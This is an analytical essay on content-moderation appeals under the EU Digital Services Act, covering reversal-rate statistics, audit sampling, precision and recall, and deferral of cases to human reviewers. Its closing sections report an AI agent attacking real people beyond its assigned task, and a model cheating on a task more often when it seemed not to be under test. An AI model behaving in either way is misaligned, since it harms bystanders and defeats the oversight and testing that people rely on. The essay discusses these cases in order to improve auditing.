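| TikTok (EU) | July to December 2025 | 15.4 million | 46.2%, fully or in part |
| Instagram (EU) | July to December 2025 | 8.7 million | 39.9%, fully or in part |
| Facebook (EU) | July to December 2025 | 6.6 million | 30.1%, fully or in part |
| YouTube (EU) | July to December 2025 | 7.0 million | 9.6%, fully or in part |
| Roblox (EU), content removals | 2025 | 374,241 | 25.5% fully, 6.8% in part |
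| Roblox (EU), account penalties | 2025 | 2,755,763 | 10.7% fully |
| Xbox, bans and other penalties | 2025 | 332,000 | 26% |

The 39.1% also covers online shops, which mostly judge product listings, so it does not measure how platforms judge speech. The fashion retailer SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the decisions its users contested, and Google Shopping reversed 90.3%.

Even the game companies count appeals differently. Xbox counts "unique" appeals, which presumably excludes repeat appeals by the same person. According to Epic Games' *DSA Transparency Report*, players of *Fortnite* and its other games can appeal each sanction only once. Roblox mentions no such limit. If a banned player appeals five times and wins on the fifth, the reversal rate is 20% per appeal but 100% per ban.

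Companies also differ in what they treat as a reversal. At Epic, a human moderator can uphold a sanction, lift it if it was a mistake, or replace it with one that better fits the offence. A replacement means the original decision applied the right rule but set the wrong penalty. Roblox recorded only 39 partial reversals among 2.76 million appeals over accounts, so it either almost never shortens a suspension on appeal or records those reductions in another category.

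Counting invalid appeals can greatly change a reversal rate. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals from people whose reports the company had rejected. Automattic approved one, rejected eight and classified 144 as invalid, for example because they did not contest any earlier decision. The success rate is 1% if all appeals are counted and 11% if only valid ones are.

A reversal doesn't always mean the original penalty was a mistake. When Roblox reviews an appeal, it considers the severity of the violation, the user's reason for appealing and their past behavior on the platform. It could therefore lift a correct penalty out of leniency because a player has a clean record, or reject a valid appeal because the player has a bad one.

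### From an error rate to a reversal rate

Let e be the share of all decisions that are wrong. Let a be the probability that somebody appeals a wrong decision, and b the probability that somebody appeals a right one. Out of N decisions, users then appeal eaN wrong ones and (1 − e)bN right ones. A perfect reviewer would reverse all the wrong decisions and none of the right ones, giving a reversal rate of

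ea / (ea + (1 − e)b)

Suppose a platform makes 100,000 decisions and 2,400 of them (2.4%) are wrong. If users appeal 40% of the wrong decisions and 2% of the right ones, the platform receives 960 justified appeals and 1,952 unjustified ones. It reverses 960 of the 2,912 appeals, a reversal rate of 33%, although its error rate is only 2.4%. The other 1,440 wrong decisions stand because nobody appealed them.

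The reversal rate depends on a and b only through their ratio. If users appealed 4% of the wrong decisions and 0.2% of the right ones, the reversal rate would still be 33%, but 96% of the mistakes would go uncorrected. The table shows the reversal rate for several error rates and ratios.

| Error rate | a = b | a = 5b | a = 20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 17% |
| 2.4% | 2.4% | 11% | 33% |
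| 10% | 10% | 36% | 69% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% | 90% |

A reversal rate of about a third is compatible with an error rate of 2.4% or 10%, depending on how selectively users appeal. Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing the law provides to a "self-graded error rate", but nobody can calculate the error rate from it without knowing a and b.

Roblox reverses 25% of contested content removals but only 11% of contested account penalties, perhaps because players have more at stake when they lose an account. They have good reason to appeal even if they know they broke the rules, since an appeal takes a few minutes and might succeed. Players who lose one item may appeal only if they think the removal was a mistake. This difference would raise b for account penalties and reduce their reversal rate, even if Roblox made both kinds of decision equally well. Roblox may also take more care over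 accounts, and the appeal figures don't show which explanation is right.

A platform can change its reversal rate without changing how well it moderates. A longer appeal form would probably discourage people who know they broke the rules more than people who feel wronged, so the rate would rise. Penalties for frivolous appeals should have a similar effect. YouTube imposed 1.5 million suspensions for "manifestly unfounded" complaints in the second half of 2025, about one for every five complaints it received. Its reversal rate is nonetheless among the lowest, perhaps because the few people who file many hopeless appeals account for much of the total. The threat of suspension may also deter some people whose complaints are justified.

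Davy points out in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* that users' willingness to appeal also differs between groups. Suppose a platform penalises people in two groups, and in each group 5% of those penalised did nothing wrong and 4% of the rest appeal. If 40% of wrongly penalised people appeal in the first group and 10% in the second, perfect review will reverse 34% of appeals from the first group and 12% from the second. Wrongful penalties are equally common in both groups, and 90% of them are never corrected in the second group, compared with 60% in the first, but a company might conclude from the reversal rates that it treats the second group more accurately.

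Real reviewers also make mistakes, and these can cancel out in the reversal rate. In the example with 2,912 appeals, suppose reviewers recognise only 70% of the 960 wrong decisions and mistakenly reverse 10% of the 1,952 right ones. They reverse 867 decisions (672 wrong and 195 right), or 30%. That is close to the 33% under perfect review, even though 288 justified appeals failed and 195 unjustified ones succeeded.

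### TikTok's precision and its appeals

According to Social Media Today, TikTok says that 97.6% of its automated enforcement decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct". The implied error rate of 2.4% is consistent with TikTok's reversal rate of 46.2% if users appeal wrong decisions about 35 times as often as right ones, which seems high but not impossible.

The absolute numbers are harder to reconcile. TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU during those six months, 93.8% of them without human review. If 2.4% of the automated removals were wrong, there were about 2.5 million mistakes. But TikTok reversed 46.2% of 15.4 million contested decisions, or about 7.1 million. Even if users had successfully appealed every mistaken automated removal, about 4.6 million reversals would remain unexplained.

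Human moderators' mistakes are unlikely to explain the extra reversals. The moderators made about 7 million of the removals, so about two-thirds of those decisions would have to be wrong. Many of the extra reversals could instead come from complaints about other decisions, such as account suspensions or TikTok's refusal to remove something a user reported. TikTok may also give users the benefit of the doubt on appeal, or use a looser standard when it confirms its own decisions. If all 7.1 million reversals did concern removals and were justified, at least 6.4% of removals were wrong, so the overall precision of removals was at most 93.6%.

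If reviewers reverse only wrong decisions, dividing reversals by total decisions gives a minimum for the error rate, because some mistakes are never appealed. This holds however selective users are about what they appeal, but both numbers must cover the same decisions. Worldwide figures for videos come closer to that. Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 175.3 million videos removed in the last quarter of 2025 and 8.4 million reinstated, or 4.8%. That is twice the error rate TikTok reports for automated decisions in the EU, though the worldwide figure includes removals that involved people, and some of the reinstated videos may have been removed in an earlier quarter.

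TikTok has also changed how it defines accuracy. TikTok's *DSA Transparency report* (2023) defined the company's error rate as the proportion of videos and advertisements reinstated after an appeal, which was about 6%. The definition does not specify whether this is a proportion of appealed items or of all removed items. The first would be a reversal rate, while the second would count every removal that nobody appealed as correct.

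TikTok's *Digital Services Act* (2025) reports 99.2% accuracy for the first half of 2025, when the company removed 27.8 million pieces of content. Six months later, accuracy was 97.6% and removals had quadrupled. The later report was among the first to fully follow the EU's common template, which includes indicators of precision and recall, as Maynard notes. Much of the increase in removals is therefore more likely to reflect a change in what TikTok counted than a fourfold rise in violations.

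Meta estimates precision by relabelling random samples of the content it has acted on (*Precision*, 2025). Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was a mistake. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives averages of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram for the first half of 2026.

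If the error rate was 10% on Facebook and 13% on Instagram, the two services' reversal rates would mean that users appealed wrong decisions about four times as often as right ones. There is no obvious reason why TikTok's users would be eight or nine times as selective as Meta's. The comparison is rough, because Meta's precision figures are worldwide and its reversal rates are for the EU, but the most likely explanation is that the two companies define or check correctness differently. If so, TikTok's 97.6% and Facebook's 90% do not show that TikTok is more accurate.

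Reversals are more informative about changes within one company. Davy notes that Meta's enforcement against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled in late 2024, to 66.6 million actions in a quarter. Appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled. Davy infers that at least some of the extra enforcement was against content that broke no rule. More lenient reviewers could have produced the same pattern, so the figures are better as a reason to investigate than as a measure of the damage. Temporary faults can also distort a half-yearly figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a "very brief period" in late 2025.

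Experts who reviewed Facebook's reporting in 2019 recommended publishing reversal rates, but not as the only public measure of accuracy. More than six years later, Davy criticised the company for still not publishing precision. Meta began publishing it in December 2025.

### Roblox's missing denominator and its one-hour reviews

Dividing the appeals in Roblox's report by the penalties it lists does not give the share of penalties that players contested. The report lists 2,755,763 appeals over accounts and 599,248 account penalties that Roblox imposed on its own initiative in the EU (420,315 suspensions and 178,933 terminations), which would put the share at 460%.

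The main reason is that "own-initiative" excludes penalties that followed another user's report, while the appeals cover those too. Players also have six months to appeal, so some appeals in early 2025 were about penalties from 2024. Repeated appeals may also add to the total.

The same division for content gives 374,241 appeals for 1,964,283 removals, or 19%. This figure has the same mismatch as the 460%, so it is just as meaningless, even though it looks much more believable. Finding out how many penalties players contest, or calculating a minimum error rate, would require the number of penalties of every origin, matched to the appeals against them.

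Similarly, the low number of appeals at Xbox doesn't show that players accepted nearly all their penalties. GamesBeat's *Xbox parsed 14.8B pieces of content, according to 2025 Transparency Report* says that about 368 million items broke Xbox's policies in 2025, more than 1,000 for every appeal. Much of this content was probably spam and other messages that Xbox blocked without penalising an account, so the sender may have had nothing to appeal.

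Roblox reports a median time of "0" hours for deciding appeals, meaning less than one hour. Fast decisions help wrongly suspended players, but the median does not show how long the slower half of appeals took, and Roblox's report does not give the share of appeals that a person decided. In *Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on behalf of the European Commission*, Virkkunen says that platforms should have qualified staff ensure fair decisions on complaints.

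Roblox could plausibly have people review every appeal. Its 3.13 million appeals come to about 8,600 a day. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take about 715 hours a day, or 89 people on eight-hour shifts, and Roblox has thousands of moderators. The fast median therefore doesn't prove that software makes the decisions.

The information the reviewer looks at matters more than the time taken. If the same model handles the appeal without the rest of the conversation, a low reversal rate indicates consistency rather than accuracy. Roblox could clarify this by reporting separate reversal rates for appeals decided by software and by people, and stating what information each had.

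### Outside reviewers and default decisions

Few EU users take a dispute to an out-of-court settlement body. Maynard counted 14,989 such disputes with the largest platforms in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Roblox had 247 in 2025, and Epic had none in the year to February 2025.

Of the 7,770 disputes with a decision, 85.5% went against the platform. Maynard suggests that users may escalate only their strongest cases, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions internally. A third explanation is that many platforms lost without anyone examining what they had removed.

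The best evidence for this comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report*, which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and other social platforms. When it accepts a case, it asks the platform for the content. If the platform doesn't provide it within 30 days, the Centre can issue a default decision in the user's favor on procedural grounds. If the dispute is about content the platform left up, the Centre can instead view the post through the user's link.

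The Centre made 10,285 decisions, of which 7,378 (72%) were default decisions. Where it reviewed the content, it overturned 1,714 platform decisions (59%) and upheld 1,193. Counting the default decisions as reversals would raise the overturn rate to 88%.

Other bodies' results also depend on whether they include cases with missing information. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, compares several of these bodies. At User Rights, in Berlin, 66% of decisions on restricted content rested on missing information that the platform was supposed to supply, and nearly all of those favoured the user. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that such bodies are needed.

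| Disputes | Cases counted | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals Centre Europe, content reviewed | 2,907 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, including defaults | 10,285 | 88% |
| User Rights, 2025 | All concluded proceedings | 84.4% |
| User Rights, 2025 | Substantive legal reviews only | 72.1% |
| Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, first half of 2025 (European Commission) | Closed cases among more than 1,800 disputes | 52% |
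| Roblox, 2025 | 89 decided disputes | 30%, including one partial reversal |

The figure for Roblox is low partly because it excludes 72 disputes that ended without a decision, either because they were inadmissible or because Roblox reversed its action first. If Roblox had reversed its action in all 72, counting them would raise the share that went against it to 61%. Such reversals could make a substantial difference, since 35.8% of completed cases at User Rights ended with the platform correcting its decision early.

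Default decisions are most common in disputes about account suspension, the harshest penalty. The Appeals Centre accepted more than 5,000 of these disputes, but received the content it needed and decided the case in fewer than 150. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. The Centre overturned 35% of the suspensions it reviewed, but those cases may not be typical of the rest. If platforms find evidence more easily when a violation is clear, the reviewed cases will make their suspensions look more accurate than they are.

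A default decision therefore does not establish whether the penalty was correct. It also often helps the user little, because the bodies' decisions are not binding. Eder and colleagues report that User Rights complainants got the outcome they wanted in 69% of cases against TikTok, but in fewer than 7% against Meta. Roblox implemented 51.9% of the outcomes in its disputes. The Appeals Centre takes 65 days on average, so a user who contests a 30-day suspension would usually have served it before winning.

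### Wrong decisions and unpopular rules

The Appeals Centre checks whether a decision followed the platform's own policies, including any exceptions the platform makes on human-rights grounds. In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though the image met Meta's requirement that nipples be blurred. The Centre overturned the removal, and Meta restored the photo for adult users. The Centre does not judge the policies themselves, so its reversals identify misapplied rules but not unjust ones.

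For hate speech, the Centre overturned 1,006 of 1,433 decisions to leave reported content up (70%) and 35 of 77 decisions to remove content (45%). These rates can't be compared directly to judge whether platforms are too lenient about hate, because different people bring the two kinds of dispute. Users contest removals of their own posts, while campaign groups bring many of the cases about content left up. Three such groups supplied more than 1,000 of the reviewed cases, and they could choose posts that clearly broke the rules. The Centre sided with the Slovak group digiQ in 84% of its cases and with the Polish group "NEVER AGAIN" in 64%. These cases are good evidence that platforms miss clear violations, particularly in smaller languages such as Slovak, but they can't show how often this happens.

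On harassment and bullying, the category closest to insults in game chat, the Centre overturned 17 of 40 removals and 29 of 79 decisions to leave content up. Some of these reversals may reflect reasonable disagreement rather than moderator error. If qualified reviewers are evenly split on whether a post breaks a vague harassment rule, an independent reviewer will overturn the platform's decision half the time, whatever it was, even though both applied the rule reasonably. The 43% overturn rate for removals could therefore come from careless moderation, a rule with no clear answer, or both. If two of the Centre's reviewers decided the same cases separately, their rate of disagreement would show how much the vagueness contributes.

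A platform could also lower its reversal rate by broadening its rule. Suppose a game that forbids harassment mutes 1,000 players for insults, and 100 of them win their appeals because they were joking with friends. If the company then bans all insults, including friendly ones, the same 100 mutes would be correct under the new rule and those players would lose their appeals. The company would record fewer mistakes, although it had muted the same people for the same words.

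## Methods for auditing an AI system that enforces rules

Users choose which decisions to appeal, so auditors cannot estimate how often a system is wrong from appeal records. They can instead draw cases at random, both from conduct the system punished and from conduct it left alone. If a game mutes a player for "uninstall, you're trash" and half the judges reviewing the case reject the mute, the system may have misapplied the rule, the rule may be too vague to settle the case, or the rule may clearly forbid something that players think it should allow. A single accuracy figure would combine these three problems, although only the first calls for a better model.

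### Separating the three quantities

The audit needs at least two kinds of panel. A rule panel gets the message, the written rule, and everything else a careful moderator would want, including the conversation and the events of the match. Its members say whether the message broke the rule, even if they disagree with the rule. A community panel sees the same material without the rule and says whether the game ought to mute people for such a message. The auditor should draw this panel at random from the game's accounts, including closed ones, and add separate panels for groups that are often targets of abuse, because "the community" may not have a single view.

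Panels should not know what the system decided. They should also see punished and unpunished messages mixed together, because people who review only suspected violations may come to expect guilt, as Riot believed had happened in its Tribunal.

With ten people on each panel, the auditor can call a verdict clear if at least eight agree.

| Quantity | How the audit measures it | What would reduce it |
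|---|---|---|
| Application error | The system's decision contradicts a clear verdict of the rule panel | A better model, more context or a different threshold |
| Disagreement within the panel | Between three and seven members of the rule panel find a violation | Clearer wording, or examples of borderline cases |
| Gap between the platform's standard and the community's | The rule panel and the community panel reach clear but opposite verdicts | A different rule |

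In a hypothetical example, players of a game send a million messages in a month, and the system mutes the writers of 10,000 of them. The auditor draws 1,000 of these mutes at random.

| Rule panel's verdict | Mutes in the sample | Community panel clearly disagrees with the rule panel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear violation | 780 | 120 |
| Disputed | 130 | Not counted |
| Clearly allowed | 90 | 10 |

The application error rate among mutes is 9%, plus or minus about 2 percentage points. Another 13% of mutes depend on how people read the rule. In 12% of mutes, the system correctly applied a rule that players clearly oppose. If the company retrained its model on the community panel's answers, it would in effect repeal the rule for those cases without telling anyone.

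Some of the clear verdicts will be due to chance. If all qualified judges were evenly split over a message and ten were chosen at random, at least eight of the ten would still find a violation about 5% of the time, and at least eight would find no violation equally often. The auditor can estimate how often chance produces a clear verdict by giving some of the messages to a second rule panel.

### Finding violations that nobody punished

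The 990,000 unpunished messages are harder to audit because few of them break the rule. The DSA makes platforms report "indicators of the accuracy" of their automated moderation, but Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) show in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that the percentage of correct decisions reveals little when violations are rare. They built a crude filter that removed news-site comments containing any of ten words. It classified nearly 95% of 1.7 million comments correctly but caught only a third of the toxic ones. Since only 5.9% of the comments were toxic, a filter that removed nothing would have classified 94% correctly.

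They recommend reporting precision and recall instead. For precision, people only have to label a random sample of what the system removed. For recall, they must also estimate how many violations it missed. If a share p of the unpunished messages are violations, the number of messages needed to estimate p to within 20% of its value, with 95% confidence, is about

n = (1.96 / 0.2)² × (1 − p) / p

The auditor would need 865 messages if p is 10%, about 9,500 if it is 1%, and about 96,000 if it is 0.1%. If 1,980 (0.2%) of the unpunished messages in the invented game are clear violations, the auditor would need about 48,000 messages.

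Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels an audit needs. The auditor samples messages with high and low classifier scores separately and weights the results, as suggested for the ToxMod recordings. A poor classifier makes the method less efficient but does not bias it, because people decide every label. In simulations by Wei and colleagues, the best version needed about half as many labels as simple random sampling.

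Suppose 1,530 of the missed violations in the game are among the 90,000 highest-scoring unpunished messages, and the other 450 are scattered among the remaining 900,000. The best split is then to label about 9,000 high-scoring and 15,700 low-scoring messages, 24,700 in all. An audit that skipped the low-scoring messages would overlook nearly a quarter of the missed violations.

A company can often accept a less precise estimate of how many violations the system missed. The system caught about 7,800 clear violations (78% of its 10,000 mutes) and missed 1,980, so its recall is about 80%. Estimating the number missed to within 20% takes 24,700 labels and puts recall between 77% and 83%. Estimating it to within 50% takes about 4,000 labels and puts recall between 72% and 89%.

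Wei and colleagues also tried the method on personal attacks in six subreddits. They estimated that moderators had removed at most 10% of the attacks in r/politics and at most 84% in r/legaladvice. These are upper limits because the researchers could not see the removed comments and counted every removal as an attack. The true figure for r/legaladvice could be much lower, because moderators there also remove many off-topic comments. If only one removal in ten was for a personal attack, moderators removed about 34% of the attacks. Outsiders therefore need access to what a platform removed as well as what it left up.

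### Judging the system or the case

Auditors who sample decisions judge moderation as a system, which is also what the legal scholar Evelyn Douek wants regulators to do. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) argues that lawmakers wrongly picture moderation as a court that applies rules to one post at a time and hears appeals. She says this leads them to give users more procedural rights, although much depends on decisions that companies make before any case arises, such as where to set a threshold. In *Governing Online Speech*, Douek (2021) had described a shift from treating posts as "trumps", rights that override competing interests, to balancing interests across the whole system.

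In the invented game, about 900 of the 10,000 mutes are application errors. Even if every one of those players appealed and won, the same system would make roughly 900 more such errors the next month.

In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Klonick (2023) replies that scholars had long described moderation as a system, and that individual decisions are essential to it. Klonick fears that presenting the two approaches as alternatives could undo hard-won protections for users, and objects to Douek's proposal for a new government agency to oversee the least visible parts of moderation. Individual rights also matter however low the error rate is. A wrongly banned player gains nothing from the accuracy of other people's bans, and the company still owes that player an explanation and a way to correct the mistake.

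Douek wants to keep individual error correction and add other tools, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. A good audit also helps individuals who never appeal. If 40 of the 90 errors in the sample involved the harmless instruction "let's kill him", the company could search for every mute over that phrase, probably about 400, and lift them all. But this would not find every mistake, because the player may be the only one who knows that the target was a friend in the same room. The company therefore has to tell the player what it decided and why, and listen to the answer.

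### What the EU's public database leaves out

Under the DSA, platforms also submit the reasons they give users, called statements of reasons, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) explains that the database records individual actions daily, whereas transparency reports give periodic totals.

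*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million statements that eight large platforms had submitted in four months. Platforms applied 99% of the decisions across the whole EU and its associated countries, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any that were limited to particular territories. Automated decisions tended to be faster and to apply more uniformly. The 99% figure suggests that platforms mostly enforce one standard throughout Europe, although it gives most weight to the platforms that make the most decisions.

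Platforms do not have to report the language of the content they moderate, so the database is a poor basis for comparing how a platform treats Polish and Portuguese speakers. Platforms also report inconsistently. Earlier studies found that X described all its decisions as manual in the database but acknowledged automated tools in its transparency reports.

Outsiders can learn little about disputed norms from the categories. A statement may give the type of violation and say whether the content was illegal or against the platform's terms, but it does not include the content. If a platform reports 10,000 cases of harassment, outsiders can't tell whether they were death threats or taunts like "get good". *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) lists this omission among the main criticisms in earlier research. Platforms can also answer "other" and add their own description,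 and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), an audit of moderation during an election, found that these descriptions differ between platforms. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) uses language models to match the database's categories to platforms' own terms. This could narrow down which rule a platform applied, but even a plausible match is a guess about why the platform made its decision.

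*Record Sufficiency* (2026) asked ten questions about what a record of a decision should preserve and applied them to 25 real statements, each from a different platform. All the published statements name the platform and say whether the decision was automated, which helps to establish responsibility. The study notes that some gaps are unavoidable because a public database has to exclude personal data. It did not examine the notices that users received, which may contain more.

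An auditor can't calculate any of the audit's three quantities from the database alone, because measuring application error and disagreement requires the content, and measuring the gap between standards also requires the community's opinion. The database also leaves out everything the platforms chose not to restrict. But it can show that a platform suddenly doubled its harassment removals, which is a good reason to ask for a sample of them. An independent auditor could examine that sample in confidence.

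### Keeping the measuring tool fixed

To know whether its forum has improved, a company must measure this year's messages and last year's in the same way. Perspective's users could not be sure that the service did this. Hartmann and colleagues surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Researchers evaluated it as a detector in 83 papers and used it as a measuring tool in 140: 50 to study online discussion, 29 to filter training data for language models and 61 to evaluate such models. The other 18 papers were critiques.

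Jigsaw retrained its toxicity model without numbering the versions. When other researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. The number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, and the ranking of 37 language models in a toxicity benchmark changed. A forum that measured abuse before and after such an update could have reported a large improvement even if its members' writing had not changed.

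Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97. Some researchers used Perspective both to label a model's training data and to evaluate the trained model, so a model could score well by repeating Perspective's mistakes. Using ToxMod to help measure its own success creates a similar problem.

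Hartmann and colleagues derive ten requirements for a replacement.

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the exact version of the model, data and metric behind every result |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, and report when these are missing |
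| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test each language and report its results separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from vendors and from whatever it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders inspect the model, training data and annotation instructions |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
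| Accountability | Audit continuously, and publish the findings and the changes made in response |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that no single funder can end the service by leaving |

Nobody has yet tested these proposals together, and they can conflict. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that contextuality and transparency both mean holding more personal data. Publishing the model would also let abusers try out insults until one passed. The uncertainty requirement suits a tool that measures opinion, but a system that imposes sanctions needs the probability that a message broke the rule.

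Reproducibility is the easiest to adopt, and probably the most urgent for a company that uses language models. Such a company should store every version of the model and policy prompt, or at least keep a fixed set of labelled messages and run every new version on them. Hartmann and colleagues also released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, so researchers can still compare later tools with Perspective after the service closes.

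### When an agent investigates and chooses the penalty

A classifier judges the message it receives. An AI agent, a model that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, could read a player's old matches, compare reports, look for linked accounts and choose a penalty. The written rule would determine even less of an agent's behavior than of a classifier's.

The agent's specification needs a standard of proof for each penalty. The threshold rule gives a minimum probability, but an agent free to keep searching can find apparent evidence against almost anyone. If it has a 1% chance of wrongly finding a violation in any one match and checks 50 matches, the chance of at least one false finding is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. The specification should therefore say which matches the agent may examine and require it to count the searches that found nothing. It should also treat reports from four friends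 as one source.

The agent needs separate instructions on proportionality, because an agent rewarded for reducing repeat offences would soon learn that permanent bans prevent them. The company has to set a maximum penalty for each offence, say how much old offences count, and require the agent to choose the mildest penalty likely to work. It could set out these rules in a table.

| Penalty | Minimum probability of a violation | Evidence required | Who decides |
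|---|---|---|---|
| Hide one message | 0.5 | The message and the conversation | Agent |
| One-day mute | 0.9 | The above, plus the events of the match | Agent, with a right of appeal to a person |
| Permanent ban | 0.99 | Serious violations in at least two matches | Person, using the agent's file |

Limits of authority cover what the agent may read, whom it may contact and which penalties it may impose. Written limits may not be enough. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined an agent that had tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its assigned task. In simulations of the same situation, the model often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. An enforcing agent may therefore exceed its limits even if it can state them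 correctly. If a game's operators want people to decide permanent bans, they should not give the agent the technical ability to impose them.

### When to hand a case to a person

The simplest approach is for the agent to refer a case to a person whenever it is unsure. In research on learning to defer, the decision also depends on whether a person would do better. *AI, Meet Human* (2024) defines a system of this kind as one that calls for a person where the machine is likely to fail and the person is likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave a method that uses samples of an expert's decisions to train a model to make that choice, and tested it on hate speech among other tasks. If a message uses slang that the agent reads correctly 70% of the time and the available reviewer only 55%, referring it makes an error more likely.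 The agent should look for a reviewer who knows the slang.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of them at the video-analysis company Zefr, let a moderating model give two kinds of uncertain answer. It could report that the evidence was inconclusive, for instance because a transcript was missing, or that the policy did not settle the case. Cases with too little evidence go to senior reviewers, while gaps in the policy go to the people who write it. The distinction is particularly useful for contested norms, because sending a case to another reviewer does not clarify a vague rule.

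The researchers then trained a second model to predict whether the first model's verdict was wrong, using these answers and the first model's confidence. In a test with GPT-4o-mini, this method referred 148 cases to people, compared with 331 for the best conventional measure of confidence. The researchers report that it cut costs by 71%, from $132 to $38.

The real saving was smaller, because their formula counts the benefit of each caught error twice. It stops charging for the error and then also subtracts the error's cost. The published scores imply that the first model made 150 mistakes, of which the new method caught about 105 and the conventional one about 117. The researchers assume that a review costs 0.64 times as much as a mistake. Measured in mistakes, the total cost is then

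new method: 45 + 0.64 × 148 ≈ 140
conventional method: 33 + 0.64 × 331 ≈ 245
no review: 150

The new method costs 43% less than the conventional one but only 7% less than having no review. At the review price in this comparison, a review is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 64% chance of being wrong. But if a wrongful ban is as bad as paying for 50 reviews, and reviewers are always right, a company should send every proposed ban with more than a 2% chance of being a mistake to a reviewer.

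Reviewers' time is also limited. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) therefore treats moderation as three linked decisions: how to classify a post, whether to queue it for review, and which case to give the next free reviewer. If an agent refers 300 cases a day and reviewers can decide 200, the backlog after 30 days is 3,000 cases, or 15 days' work. The specification should define what happens to the player while a case waits. Hiding the disputed message until a reviewer is free does much less harm than suspending the account.

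### When the system can tell that it is being tested

These tests assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in ordinary use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned in December that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

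A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results tentative, and they concern one artificial task rather than moderation. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company reported signs of test awareness in 43% of one model's audit transcripts but gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

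An enforcing agent might investigate carefully when a case looks invented and take shortcuts when it looks real. The random samples described above largely avoid this problem, because the agent made those decisions before anyone selected them for the audit. Auditors still need invented cases to test situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. To check whether invented cases are realistic enough, an auditor can run old cases through the test environment with their original evidence. If the agent imposes milder penalties there than the same version did in live use, its good results on invented cases are unreliable.
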